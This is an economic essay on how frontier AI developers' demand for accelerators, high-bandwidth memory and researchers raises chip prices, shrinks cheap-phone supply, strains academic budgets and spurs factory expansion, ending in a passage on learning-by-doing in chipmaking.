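# How building frontier AI models affects chip markets and the allocation of researchers

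## What these side effects are and why they arise

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. This takes advanced chips and experienced researchers, and the supply of both grows slowly. When a developer buys more chips or hires more researchers, it therefore changes prices, pay and availability for others who need them, including phone makers, university laboratories and rival developers. Over time, its spending also pays for new factories and draws new people into the field, and it may change how fast AI advances.

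Building AI models can make phones more expensive to produce. When a developer needs more computing power, it or its cloud provider orders accelerators, the chips that carry out AI models' calculations. Most are GPUs, and each comes with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's HBM. They also make DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and PCs, which requires the same factory space and silicon wafers. HBM earns more, so the memory makers have moved wafers to it. According to *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), by the market research firm IDC, memory then made up 15 to 20% of the parts cost of a mid-range phone, or $30 to $40 on a phone with $200 of parts. By August 2026 memory costs had risen more than 300% in a year, according to IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026). That would add at least $90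 to $120 to the cost of the phone's parts if the manufacturer paid the whole increase.

The manufacturer can then charge more, fit less memory or drop the model. Apple, Google and Samsung added roughly $100 to the price of their premium phones this summer, and Google also cut the basic memory of its Pixel 11 Pro models from 16GB to 12GB, according to IT-Online's *RAMageddon puts pressure on smartphone prices* (2026). Makers of cheap phones have been dropping models. IDC now expects the average phone price to rise 28.7% in 2026, according to Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). Part of that rise comes from cheap phones being discontinued, not from the same phone costing more.

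The phone buyer at the end of this chain feels an indirect effect of building a model, and may never have used one. Direct effects come from the model once it exists, such as the work people do with it, the frauds criminals commit with it, and the accidents it causes. Assembling the chips and people to build the model causes the indirect effects, which would occur even if the developer trained the model and then deleted it unused. Making a model safer reduces the direct harms but doesn't help the phone buyer. It may slightly increase demand for accelerators and researchers, since safety research needs both.

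### Five terms

An externality is a gain or loss that a decision causes for people who took no part in it, and that the decision-maker does not share. Externalities can be harmful, as when a neighbour practises the drums at midnight, or beneficial, as when a neighbour gets vaccinated.

Suppose a wedding party books most of the hotel rooms in a small town. Other travellers pay more that weekend, and the hotel owners receive the extra money. Economists call this a pecuniary externality; a plainer name is "price-only externality". It works only through market prices, so one side's loss is another's gain. Much of the phone case is like this, because the extra money that phone buyers pay goes largely to memory makers, who are reporting record results. Such a transfer can still matter, for example when the people paying are much poorer than the people receiving. But if a chip purchase brings a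 dangerous capability forward by some months, the effect is of a different kind, because no seller gains what the public loses.

The counterfactual is what would have happened if the developer had not acted. For example, if a developer cancels an order for accelerators, they may go to the next customer in the queue rather than sit unused.

A marginal effect is the difference between what happens with one more purchase, hire or project and what happens without it. An extra car delays nobody on an empty road but delays everyone behind it at rush hour. The marginal effect can be very different from the average effect. Together, AI data centres have clearly made memory more expensive, but showing how much one developer's latest order contributed requires a separate argument.

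Elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity supplied or demanded changes when the price rises by 1%. If the price of petrol rises by 10% and drivers buy 3% less, the elasticity of demand is −0.3. When the elasticity of supply is close to zero, a new buyer leads to almost no extra output and gets most of what it buys by outbidding other buyers.

### Why chips and researchers are slow to increase

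Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) outlines the supply chain for accelerators. A company such as Nvidia, Google or AMD designs the chip. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures other firms' designs), makes the processor using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Memory makers ship HBM to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave install the finished accelerators in data centres and rent them to customers, including AI developers. The slowest of these steps limits how fast output can grow.

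In 2025 the bottlenecks in making AI chips were packaging and memory. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs, estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value that year, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor output. That probably explains why the shortage reached phone buyers through memory. Phones also need processors from TSMC, but AI chips took up only a modest share of those production lines.

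Even in existing factories, manufacturing takes months. TSMC makes the processors about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships. New factories take years. Micron does not expect its first plant in New York to begin production until 2030, and Samsung expects tight memory supply through 2028. In late 2025, when prices were already climbing, IDC forecast that DRAM supply would grow 16% in 2026, which is slower than normal for the industry. Memory supply therefore looks very inelastic in the short run. The long lead times also push large customers to book early, which leaves later buyers to compete for the remaining supply. Some cloud companies have secured memory through 2030 and 2031, according to ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage*.

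Researchers are scarce for a different reason, which is that they take a long time to train. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) lists the supply of talented researchers and engineers, and the time it takes to train them, among the things AI progress depends on. A doctorate takes around five years. The experience developers want most, running very large training jobs, is hard to get without access to thousands of accelerators, so a developer that needs ten such people this year must hire nearly all of them away from other employers. When Meta set out to catch up in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages and hand-delivered soup to them, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) recounts.

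### How much money is involved

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies spent $156.1 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026 and were on trend to spend $770 billion for the year and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing by about 70% a year, which implies roughly $450 billion in 2025. Planned spending for 2026 is roughly $220 billion at Amazon, $200 billion at Alphabet (Google's parent), $170 billion at Microsoft and $140 billion at Meta, converted from the kronor figures in Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, a Swedish news report that draws on Reuters. Not all of this money goes to AI, but Epoch AI expects AI capital spending across all companies to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1% of world output.

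Developers' own spending is smaller and growing faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Its share prospectus, updated in November 2026, disclosed $895.4 billion of commitments running to 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. An earlier version, which Reuters saw in September, listed at least $518 billion of commitments over a decade with six partners. About 80% of that sum either could not be canceled or had to be paid regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*.

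A binding promise affects the chip market well before the buyer pays, because suppliers can reserve capacity and borrow against it. But adding these promises to the cloud companies' capital spending would count some chips twice, because when Anthropic pays Amazon for computing power, it is renting equipment that Amazon bought with its capital spending.

### Whose demand it is

Frontier developers account for only part of the building boom. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. The cloud companies that own it serve many other customers, and Google and Meta also run large numbers of accelerators for advertising and content recommendation. The companies' roles also overlap. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, investors and competitors, and SpaceXAI rents data centres to Anthropic while training its own models.

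Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2022. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives middle estimates for December 2025 of 1.7 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. Together, the five account for about 6.1 million of the perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide, or a little under 40%. The estimates have wide ranges, especially for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, whose parent companies do not publish how they divide their chips. If the delay between a chip's sale and its first use is longer, the share would be closer to half.

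Only some of that compute goes into building models. The rest runs finished models to answer users' requests. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. Epoch AI and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* report spending figures for three other developers. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers much smaller than the five above.

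| Developer and period | Compute for research and training | Compute for serving customers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $2.4 billion | Tom's Hardware, from the company's filing |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | Epoch AI |
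| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | Epoch AI |

(Anthropic's figure for research and training in 2026 includes its own staff's use of its models, and free access for the public accounts for up to $640 million more.)

By a rough calculation, building frontier models used a fifth to a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, assuming the five large developers put between half and two-thirds of their compute into research and training. That share is probably rising, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been quadrupling their compute each year while the world total has been tripling. At those rates, their combined share of the total would double in about two and a half years.

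Chips can also move between training and serving more easily than the table suggests, so the current split doesn't show how they would be used if a developer trained less. Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and says that customers want more than it can supply. If it decided not to train a particular model, it would probably use the freed chips to serve paying customers, and phone makers would not get any memory back.

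### Where the question comes from

Economists have long studied how large buyers affect markets, but the argument about frontier developers started among people worried about the risks of AI. In 2021, a group of researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, saying they would put safety first. Their supporters hoped that a careful company at the frontier could study the most capable models and set standards that rivals would feel pressure to match. Critics replied that staying at the frontier means raising billions of dollars, buying the same chips as everyone else and recruiting from the same small pool of researchers. They argued that each success also attracts more investors, which speeds up the whole field regardless of what the founders intended.

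Much of the dispute is about what would have happened otherwise. Defenders of the rapid scaling of language models around 2020 said another company would soon have done the same. Critics point out that Google's leadership and Chinese investors held back from spending on that scale until ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had shown there was a market.

Christiano, a safety researcher, considered the narrower question of whether people who test language models should publish what the models can do, given that the results might attract investment. He thought the acceleration was real but smaller than many feared. In his view, enthusiasts were already pushing hard enough to meet diminishing returns from compute, money and the training of new scientists, so each additional enthusiast added less. He also expected slower progress later to offset part of any speed-up. He found the more extreme claims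 inconsistent, because the shares of acceleration that people attributed to new recruits, new ideas, press attention and popular products seemed to total far more than 100%.

The point is a good argument against the claim that a single company accounts for most of the field's speed, but a weaker one against the claim that it accounts for, say, a tenth. The companies have also grown since Christiano wrote in 2023. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of that year and 1.7 million two years later, which was 10 to 15% of the AI compute running worldwide at the time.

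## How chip purchases raise prices and push out other buyers

Memory factories already run day and night, so they can barely raise this year's output, even if buyers offer more. Suppose the world's factories make 100 wafers of memory a month, all for phones and PCs, and AI companies then want to buy 10. If the factories can make only two more by running their machines harder, phone and PC makers must buy eight fewer. If those makers buy 3% less for each 10% rise in price, the price must rise by about 27% to reduce their purchases by that much.

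A small shortfall can therefore raise prices a lot. TrendForce, a market research firm, estimates that DRAM supply will fall only 1 to 2% short of demand in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman meets with Samsung leadership to secure more RAM* (2026). The same article quotes a forecast that DRAM revenue will rise 177% in 2026, to about $416 billion. If the quantity of memory grows by 16%, as IDC forecast in late 2025, buyers will pay roughly $240 billion more than the same memory would have cost at 2025 prices. Part of that increase reflects a shift towards HBM, which costs more per gigabyte. Most of the extra $240 billion is a transfer to memory makers, and AI companies pay a good share of it.

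Chip sellers sometimes charge less than the highest price a buyer would pay and choose whom to supply. They put other buyers on a waiting list or turn them away, so price statistics understate the shortage.

### Long contracts and chosen customers

HBM makers now ration this way. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) reports that Samsung has sold all the HBM it will make in 2027, and that SK Hynix has contracts or negotiations covering its output through 2029. SK Hynix's head of HBM sales told investors that customers were asking for more than twice what the company could supply. If price alone determined who got the chips, it would have risen until buyers dropped about half of those requests.

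Very large customers book supply furthest ahead. In July 2026 Samsung and the chip designer Broadcom agreed on a five-year partnership worth $200 billion, and SK Group was pursuing memory deals worth $750 billion with Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nearly $1 trillion in deals*. These totals overstate firm memory orders because the largest part, more than $500 billion with Nvidia, is a letter of intent that also covers Nvidia GPUs supplied to SK's telecoms company.

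The market for rented accelerators works similarly. Many of its suppliers are "neoclouds", young cloud providers such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out GPUs. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 providers and customers each month and arranges some rentals itself, describes how capacity is divided in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). AI developers dominate the contracts of four to five years, which often cover 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's newest chips at a time. A neocloud can borrow against such a contract and sell to one customer instead of dozens. Smaller AI companies mostly sign for one to three years. Much of the capacity offered by the hour is what remains after these longer contracts are filled.

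By March 2026, very few GPUs were left to rent. When SemiAnalysis tried to rent 64 H100s or H200s, a small order by industry standards, half the providers it asked had none available. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Some large neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers, and some tenants were subletting parts of their clusters.

Developers were also keeping the older chips they rented. When a contract for H100s ran out, they often renewed it, in some cases at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. A start-up might otherwise have rented those chips. Because the chips never returned to the open market, the renewals affected prices there only indirectly, by leaving other buyers to bid for the remaining supply.

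Hourly prices can also hide a shortage because providers usually post a fixed rate and change it only occasionally. Rising demand therefore fills the available machines before it raises the rate. SemiAnalysis regards the share of machines in use as a better signal than the posted price.

### What an accelerator cost to rent in 2026

The cost of renting Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, rose even though most of the industry expected it to fall sharply as the newer B200 spread. Accelerator rents normally fall as newer models arrive. The size of the increase depends on the measure, and published figures differ.

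According to SemiAnalysis, the rate customers negotiate for one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, an index of completed rentals from neoclouds, which gives more weight to large deals, stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate across 36 listings was $3.53. Advertised rates apply to small rentals with no commitment, so it is unsurprising that they are higher.

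Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) tracks posted prices at 75 providers and groups the chips by age. The median for the newest group, which includes the B200, rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the group with the A100, H100 and H200 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. Both medians depend on which chips and providers have listings that month, and a sold-out provider may still display its old price.

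The most widely repeated figures come from Ornn Data, through a blog post by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Asianet Newsable and a Russian article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), both report on Ornn's data in October but give different increases since January.

| Chip | Rise since January, Asianet Newsable | Rise since January, Russian article |
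|---|---|---|
| A100 | some rise, no figure | 9% |
| H100 | 35% | 54% |
| H200 | 160% | 143% |
| B200 | 120% | 111% |

The second column may show how far each chip's rent was above the level expected if chips lost value steadily over six years. Andreessen Horowitz also calculated this, and Asianet Newsable gives the range of results as 9% to 143%, which matches the lowest and highest numbers in the Russian list. On this reading, the H100's rent rose 35% and was 54% above the expected level. The H200 figures don't fully fit, though, because a rent that has risen 160% since January should be even further above a level that has been falling since then. I trust the direction and rough size of these figures more than any single percentage.

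According to the Russian article, most rental prices in Ornn's data fell in the first quarter, with the H100 and B200 dropping to about 23% below their January level, before prices recovered in April and May. Tunguz, an investor who follows the same index, reports that the B200 rose 114%, from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. That increase looks larger because it is measured from the low point. If $2.31 was 23% below the January price, the B200 cost about $3 an hour in January, and the late April price was about 65% higher.

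SemiAnalysis reports that the market tightened steadily over the same months, with prices for one-year H100 contracts rising 15 to 20% in February alone. Ornn's index tracks short-term rentals on the spot market, while SemiAnalysis's tracks longer contracts. Short-term rentals can get cheaper for a few weeks while year-long contracts become scarce. That explains only part of the difference, since SemiAnalysis also found hourly capacity sold out for all GPU types.

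### From data centres to cheap phones

Less memory is available for phones when makers switch production lines to HBM and AI servers. Each wafer moved to HBM removes more gigabytes of ordinary memory than it adds of HBM, because HBM chips are larger than ordinary DRAM chips of the same capacity and some stacks fail in assembly. By December 2026, supply agreements and locked-in AI orders accounted for about half of the available capacity for DRAM and for NAND, the memory that stores files, according to IDC figures that Gangwar reports.

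Some of that memory goes unused at first, but phone makers still can't buy it. Data-centre operators have sometimes secured chips before they had the electricity or buildings to run them, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026).

Contract prices for DRAM and HBM then nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in *AI is gobbling up the world's memory chips* (Yang and Chang, 2026). TechSpot reports that in the second quarter, average DRAM prices rose another 47% and NAND prices rose 63%. DRAM prices therefore almost tripled over the two quarters.

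Device makers passed this on by charging more or fitting less memory. iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026*, which reproduces an IDC text, gives the example of a phone that had 12GB of memory and 256GB of storage a year earlier and now comes with 8GB and 128GB for the same price. Average prices don't reflect such reductions.

Neither approach works well for very cheap phones, because memory makes up too much of their cost and their buyers can't pay much more. IDC analysts Popal and Jeronimo (2026) concluded in February that phones under $100 had become permanently uneconomical. Manufacturers shipped 171 million of them in 2025. IDC now expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

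That loss of 353 million cheap phones is larger than the fall in the whole market, which IDC puts at about 314 million over the same two years. Shipments of phones above $200 would therefore rise slightly. Part of that rise will come from people trading up, and part from price increases that take a phone from, say, $180 to $220.

IDC has revised its forecasts repeatedly. It first warned that the phone market could shrink by up to 5% in 2026 (Tech Newsday, *IDC warns global PC shipments could further drop in 2026*) and the PC market by up to 9% (Tom's Hardware, *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite*). The February figures below come from IDC (2026) and from Popal and Jeronimo; the May figures from IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026); and the August and December figures from Gangwar and TechSpot.

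| IDC forecast | Phones, 2026 | Phones, 2027 | Average phone price, 2026 | PCs, 2026 | PCs, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warnings | down by up to 5% | | | down by up to 9% | |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | +1.9% | $523 | −11.3% | flat |
| May 2026 | −13.9% | −1.1% | $550 | | |
| August 2026 | | about 1,025 million units | | | |
| December 2026 | −14% | −12.6%, to 953 million units | about $585 | −13.9% | −11.2% |

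Between August and December, IDC cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million phones. It now expects the average phone to cost $682 and PC prices to rise 15.7% that year. Phone makers' revenue would still grow 1.9% in 2027, so buyers as a group would pay more for fewer phones.

Manufacturers shipped 15.8 million fewer PCs in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a drop of 20.1%, after a drop of 3.8% in the second quarter.

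Phone shipments are expected to fall most where people buy cheap phones. In its May forecast, IDC expected shipments in 2026 to fall 23% in the Middle East and Africa, 19% in Central and Eastern Europe, and 14% in Asia outside China and Japan, but only 6.3% in North America, where 60% of phones shipped in early 2026 cost more than $800. Apple and Samsung had also secured memory early, so they could supply customers whom smaller Android brands had to turn away. Describing the price rise as a transfer to memory makers omits the main harm to first-time buyers in places like Lagos, who may have to go without a smartphone.

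IDC expects relief in the second half of 2028, when new factories open, though AI and server customers will probably get much of the new memory first.

### OpenAI's 900,000 wafers

The clearest case of a single developer's demand dates from 1 October 2025, when OpenAI announced partnerships with Samsung and SK Hynix for Stargate, its data-centre programme. OpenAI (2025) said the two companies would expand production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". News reports soon recast this target as OpenAI buying 40% of the world's memory.

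Samsung and SK Group described the number differently in their announcements. Samsung called it OpenAI's projected demand, "up to" 900,000 wafers, which Samsung would help meet. SK Group described it as demand for HBM that SK Hynix would prepare to meet, and said it was more than double the industry's HBM capacity. A South Korean presidential adviser said that OpenAI was seeking to order the wafers in 2029, according to a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, *OpenAI taps South Korea's Samsung, SK Hynix for Stargate AI chips* (2025).

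The 40% comes from dividing 900,000 wafers a month by the world's DRAM capacity in 2025. Tom's Hardware put that capacity at 2.07 million, which gives 43%. New Kerala cites 1.5 million, which would give 60%. These percentages all compare a target for 2029 with 2025 capacity, so the share will be smaller if capacity grows by then.

Analysts valued the wafers at more than 100 trillion won, or about $70 billion. That is plausible for one year's supply at the full rate, because it comes to about $6,500 a wafer, close to the industry's average revenue per wafer in 2025.

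Both Korean companies signed non-binding letters of intent, and Jie describes the 900,000 wafers as a production target rather than a firm order. In September 2026 OpenAI's Korean office said it had "nothing new to announce" beyond the existing partnership, according to The Korea Times' *'Nothing new to announce' on possible chip collaboration with Samsung* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met about 50 Samsung executives at the end of October, but neither side announced a memory deal, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* (2026).

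Samsung is reportedly supplying HBM for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first in-house chip, according to TrendForce's *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* (2026). Samsung planned to supply up to 800 million gigabits in the second half of 2026, according to a Korean newspaper report cited in Business Day's *Samsung Electronics to supply HBM4 chips for OpenAI's first in-house AI processor* (2026). That is enough for about 2.8 million stacks, or 33 million memory chips. If a wafer yields 200 to 400 working chips, Samsung would need 14,000 to 28,000 wafers a month, or about 2 to 3% of the 900,000. OpenAI uses more memory than this, because the Nvidia accelerators it rents also contain HBM.

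The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* argues that OpenAI's letter of intent raised prices, even though it was non-binding, by changing what memory makers chose to produce and for whom. It cites Micron's decision to leave the consumer memory business. The argument is plausible, because a PC maker who reads that one customer may want 40% of world output has good reason to order early, and early orders raise prices now. But cloud companies were increasing their AI budgets in the same months, which could also explain the timing. A year later, SK Hynix had twice as many requests as it could meet, which suggests that other customers would have bought whatever memory OpenAI didn't buy.

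In a podcast in October 2026, Altman defended the shift of memory towards data centres, calling it "quite terrible" that so much DRAM sits in personal computers, where it is often idle, when a data centre could share it among many users. A laptop's memory does sit unused overnight, but its owner can use it without a subscription or an internet connection, a benefit that hours of use don't measure.

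### Universities, public computing centres and start-ups

A university research group usually works from a grant that doesn't grow when hardware prices do. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU that a laboratory might buy, listed at about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and now lists at $16,000, according to The New Indian Express. A $100,000 grant would have bought eleven at launch and buys six today. Renting has become more expensive too. At SemiAnalysis's contract prices, $50,000 paid for about 29,000 hours on an H100 in October 2025 and about 21,000 hours five months later.

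Public supercomputing centres face a similar problem on a larger scale, because they tend to buy one big machine every few years on a fixed budget. Memory accounts for about a third of data-centre spending, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's Altman meets Samsung executives as chip crunch deepens*. If memory is a third of a planned machine's cost and memory prices rise by half before the centre orders it, the same budget buys a machine about 14% smaller.

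These sums measure lost purchasing power, which is easier to establish than lost research. A group with its own GPUs, or with time on an existing national machine, may notice little until the equipment needs replacing. Some work has become cheaper. In Sarı's index, the median posted rent for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026. Students can still run small experiments at low cost, but groups that want to study large models need the chips whose prices have risen most.

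Suppliers now also look for customers who can commit for years and pay part of the price in advance, and few academic groups could promise either. SemiAnalysis found smaller AI companies signing contracts of more than four years and paying over 20% in advance to secure capacity.

According to The New Indian Express, large companies protect themselves with long-term agreements, while small cloud providers and start-ups have less bargaining power. CloudPe, an Indian provider that bought many of its GPUs before the surge, still expects rental prices in India to rise 15 to 20% over the next 12 to 18 months. Tunguz (2026) predicted in April that start-ups would end up competing more on access to infrastructure than on how quickly they improve their products. By Tunguz's account, the shortage had also affected frontier developers, causing outages at Anthropic and forcing OpenAI to cancel products.

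### Other causes of the price rises

IDC names AI demand as the main cause of the price rise, but several other factors contributed. Yang and Chang note that memory was for years a modest business with much thinner profit margins than advanced processors. Makers may therefore have had little reason to build spare capacity, which would help explain why production couldn't respond, but not why prices rose when they did.

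The war between the United States and Iran raised oil and transport costs, and in May IDC named it as a second reason for the fall in phone shipments. The war's contribution looks small, because IDC had already forecast a 12.9% decline on 26 February, two days before the war began, and its May forecast was only one percentage point worse.

US tariffs may have raised prices in the United States, but they don't explain the worldwide pattern well. A tariff affects buyers in the country that imposes it, and North America has had one of the mildest declines. However, buyers there choose more expensive phones, in which memory is a smaller part of the cost, and this could mask some effect of the tariffs.

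Server manufacturers and cloud providers made the shortage worse. SemiAnalysis reports that when memory prices jumped in January 2026, server manufacturers raised their own prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud providers then delayed or abandoned new clusters, which left fewer accelerators to rent. Others rushed to buy hardware before it got more expensive, which pushed prices up further.

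It is harder to tell how much of the AI demand comes from building models and how much from running them for customers. SemiAnalysis attributes the surge of early 2026 mainly to the use of models, including coding agents, image and video generation, and freely downloadable models. Tunguz points out that B200 prices jumped around the time of each major model release since September 2025. This is weak evidence that building models increases demand for running them by attracting new users, because developers now release models so often that almost any price jump will fall close to a release.

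Building frontier models used about a fifth to a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If AI takes half of all memory capacity, and building frontier models uses memory in proportion to compute, then it takes roughly 10 to 12% of the world's memory. In the 100-wafer example, a purchase of about that size raised the price by 27%. Stopping frontier model building would affect prices less than this example implies if customers who want to run existing models took over the capacity, and SK Hynix's order book suggests that many would.

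## How lasting demand expands chip production and speeds up hardware progress

When a shortage lasts, manufacturers expand their factories. In the earlier example, phone and PC makers lost eight of their 100 wafers a month to AI companies. If the memory makers then build lines for another eight wafers a month, phone and PC makers can buy as much as before, and the price falls back towards its old level. Supply is much more elastic over several years than over several months. The boom may leave chips cheaper than they would otherwise have been, because manufacturers improve with practice and a bigger market pays for more research.

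Chipmakers build new factories only if they believe demand will last, because a factory costs billions of dollars and earns nothing for years. Advance orders help give them that confidence. TSMC plans its capacity with its customers, such as Nvidia, and with their customers, mainly the cloud companies. These discussions now start at least two to three years ahead, according to a TSMC call reproduced on SemiWiki, an industry forum.

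### How long each stage takes

| Way to raise output | Rough time from decision to extra chips |
|---|---|
| More wafers from existing machines | months |
| More packaging lines | about a year, if a building is ready |
| More lithography machines | a year or more, longer if ASML has to expand |
| A new memory or processor factory | two to three years, often longer in the United States |
| A new generation of chip technology | five to seven years |

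The five-to-seven-year figure comes from TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and covers developing the technology, building the capacity and reaching high volume. The other times are typical for the industry and vary widely by site.

TSMC is already using the quickest methods of expanding production. It is converting machines from its 5-nanometre process to the newer 3-nanometre one, which many AI chips need, and shifting work between production lines. New buildings take longer. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on TSMC's October earnings call, describes a second Arizona factory whose building is finished and whose machines are being installed. Volume production there should start in the third quarter of 2027, most of a year after the call. TSMC also announced another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, for the first half of 2028.

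Lithography machines could limit the expansion of chip production, since ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced ones. TSMC told investors in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks, because it plans with its equipment suppliers well in advance. Its forecast is reassuring about its own orders, but less so about those of a rival that decides to expand late.

### What the chipmakers are building

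TSMC spent $40.9 billion on factories and equipment in 2025, according to Longport (2026), an investor news feed. *TSMC raises 2026 capex to as much as $64B* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the company first planned to spend $52 to $56 billion in 2026, then raised that to $60 to $64 billion in July. The new budget is roughly 50% more than TSMC spent in 2025. Between 70% and 80% of it is for advanced processes, and 10% to 20% is for packaging, testing and related work.

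By the end of September TSMC had spent $40.64 billion of this, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. It must spend more than $19 billion in the last quarter, compared with $13.8 billion in the third, to reach even the bottom of its range. Spending on this scale is hard to speed up further at short notice.

TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide, according to 张. It plans 13 factories in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next several years. It used to have only four or five new factory buildings under construction at a time, according to SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Analysts expect it to spend about $75 billion in 2027, and the bank UBS forecasts $90 billion. Even so, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects shortages to continue into 2027 and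 beyond, according to Mujtaba, in *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*.

Memory makers have at least as much reason to build. In October Samsung forecast that its third-quarter operating profit would be more than 780% higher than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). Memory makers' long HBM contracts also make a new plant less risky. But new supply is slow to arrive, and IDC doesn't expect the shortage to ease before the second half of 2028. At the 16% growth that IDC forecast for 2026, DRAM output would take almost five years to double.

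### Learning by doing

Economists call the fall in cost that comes with production experience "learning by doing." In chipmaking, costs fall mainly because the yield, the share of chips that work, rises. Irwin and Klenow (1994) report in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* that as much as 90% of output can be faulty early in a memory chip's life, and that the faulty share can drop below 10% with experience. Because a wafer costs about the same to process however many of its chips work, raising the yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each working chip by almost 90%.

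The standard formula is

C(Q) = C1 × Q^(−b)

Here Q is the cumulative number of units made, C1 is the cost of the first unit, and C(Q) is the cost of the latest one. Each doubling of Q multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b), so the cost falls by a fixed share, 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

Suppose a factory makes 1,000 wafers a month, and the first thousand cost $20,000 each. With a 20% learning rate, the cost per wafer falls 20% each time cumulative output doubles, so it is $16,000 after two months, $12,800 after four and $10,240 after eight. The next 20% reduction takes another eight months, and the one after that takes sixteen. Extra orders therefore lower costs most when a product is new. For an established product, a 10% increase in cumulative output lowers the cost by only about 3%.

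Irwin and Klenow estimated the learning rate for DRAM from quarterly data on 32 firms and seven generations of chips between 1974 and 1992. The data included prices and each firm's shipments but not costs. To infer costs, they assumed that firms competed by choosing how much to produce, and that buyers would take about 1.8% more chips for each 1% fall in price. They could then use a firm's market share to calculate how much of each price was profit. The estimated learning rate ranged from 10% to 27% and averaged 20%.

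They also modeled how much firms learn from each other's output. They estimated that a firm learns about 30% as much from a chip made by a rival as from one it makes itself, whether the rival is in the same country or abroad.

If a firm has made one million chips and its rivals have made four million, its effective experience is 1 + 0.3 × 4, or 2.2 million chips. More than half of that comes from rivals. But another 100,000 chips of its own would lower its costs by about 1.4%, while another 100,000 from rivals would lower them by about 0.4%. So an AI developer's orders mainly help the supplier that gets them, but also help its competitors somewhat.

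*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar model to foundries that make non-memory chips, so it is probably more relevant to AI processors than a memory study that ends in 1992. It uses 17,089 survey responses by chip buyers between 2004 and 2019, covering about a fifth of the wafers ordered by companies without factories. It estimates a learning rate of 22.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 28%. A foundry learned about seven times as much from its own output of a given technology as from the same amount made in another country.

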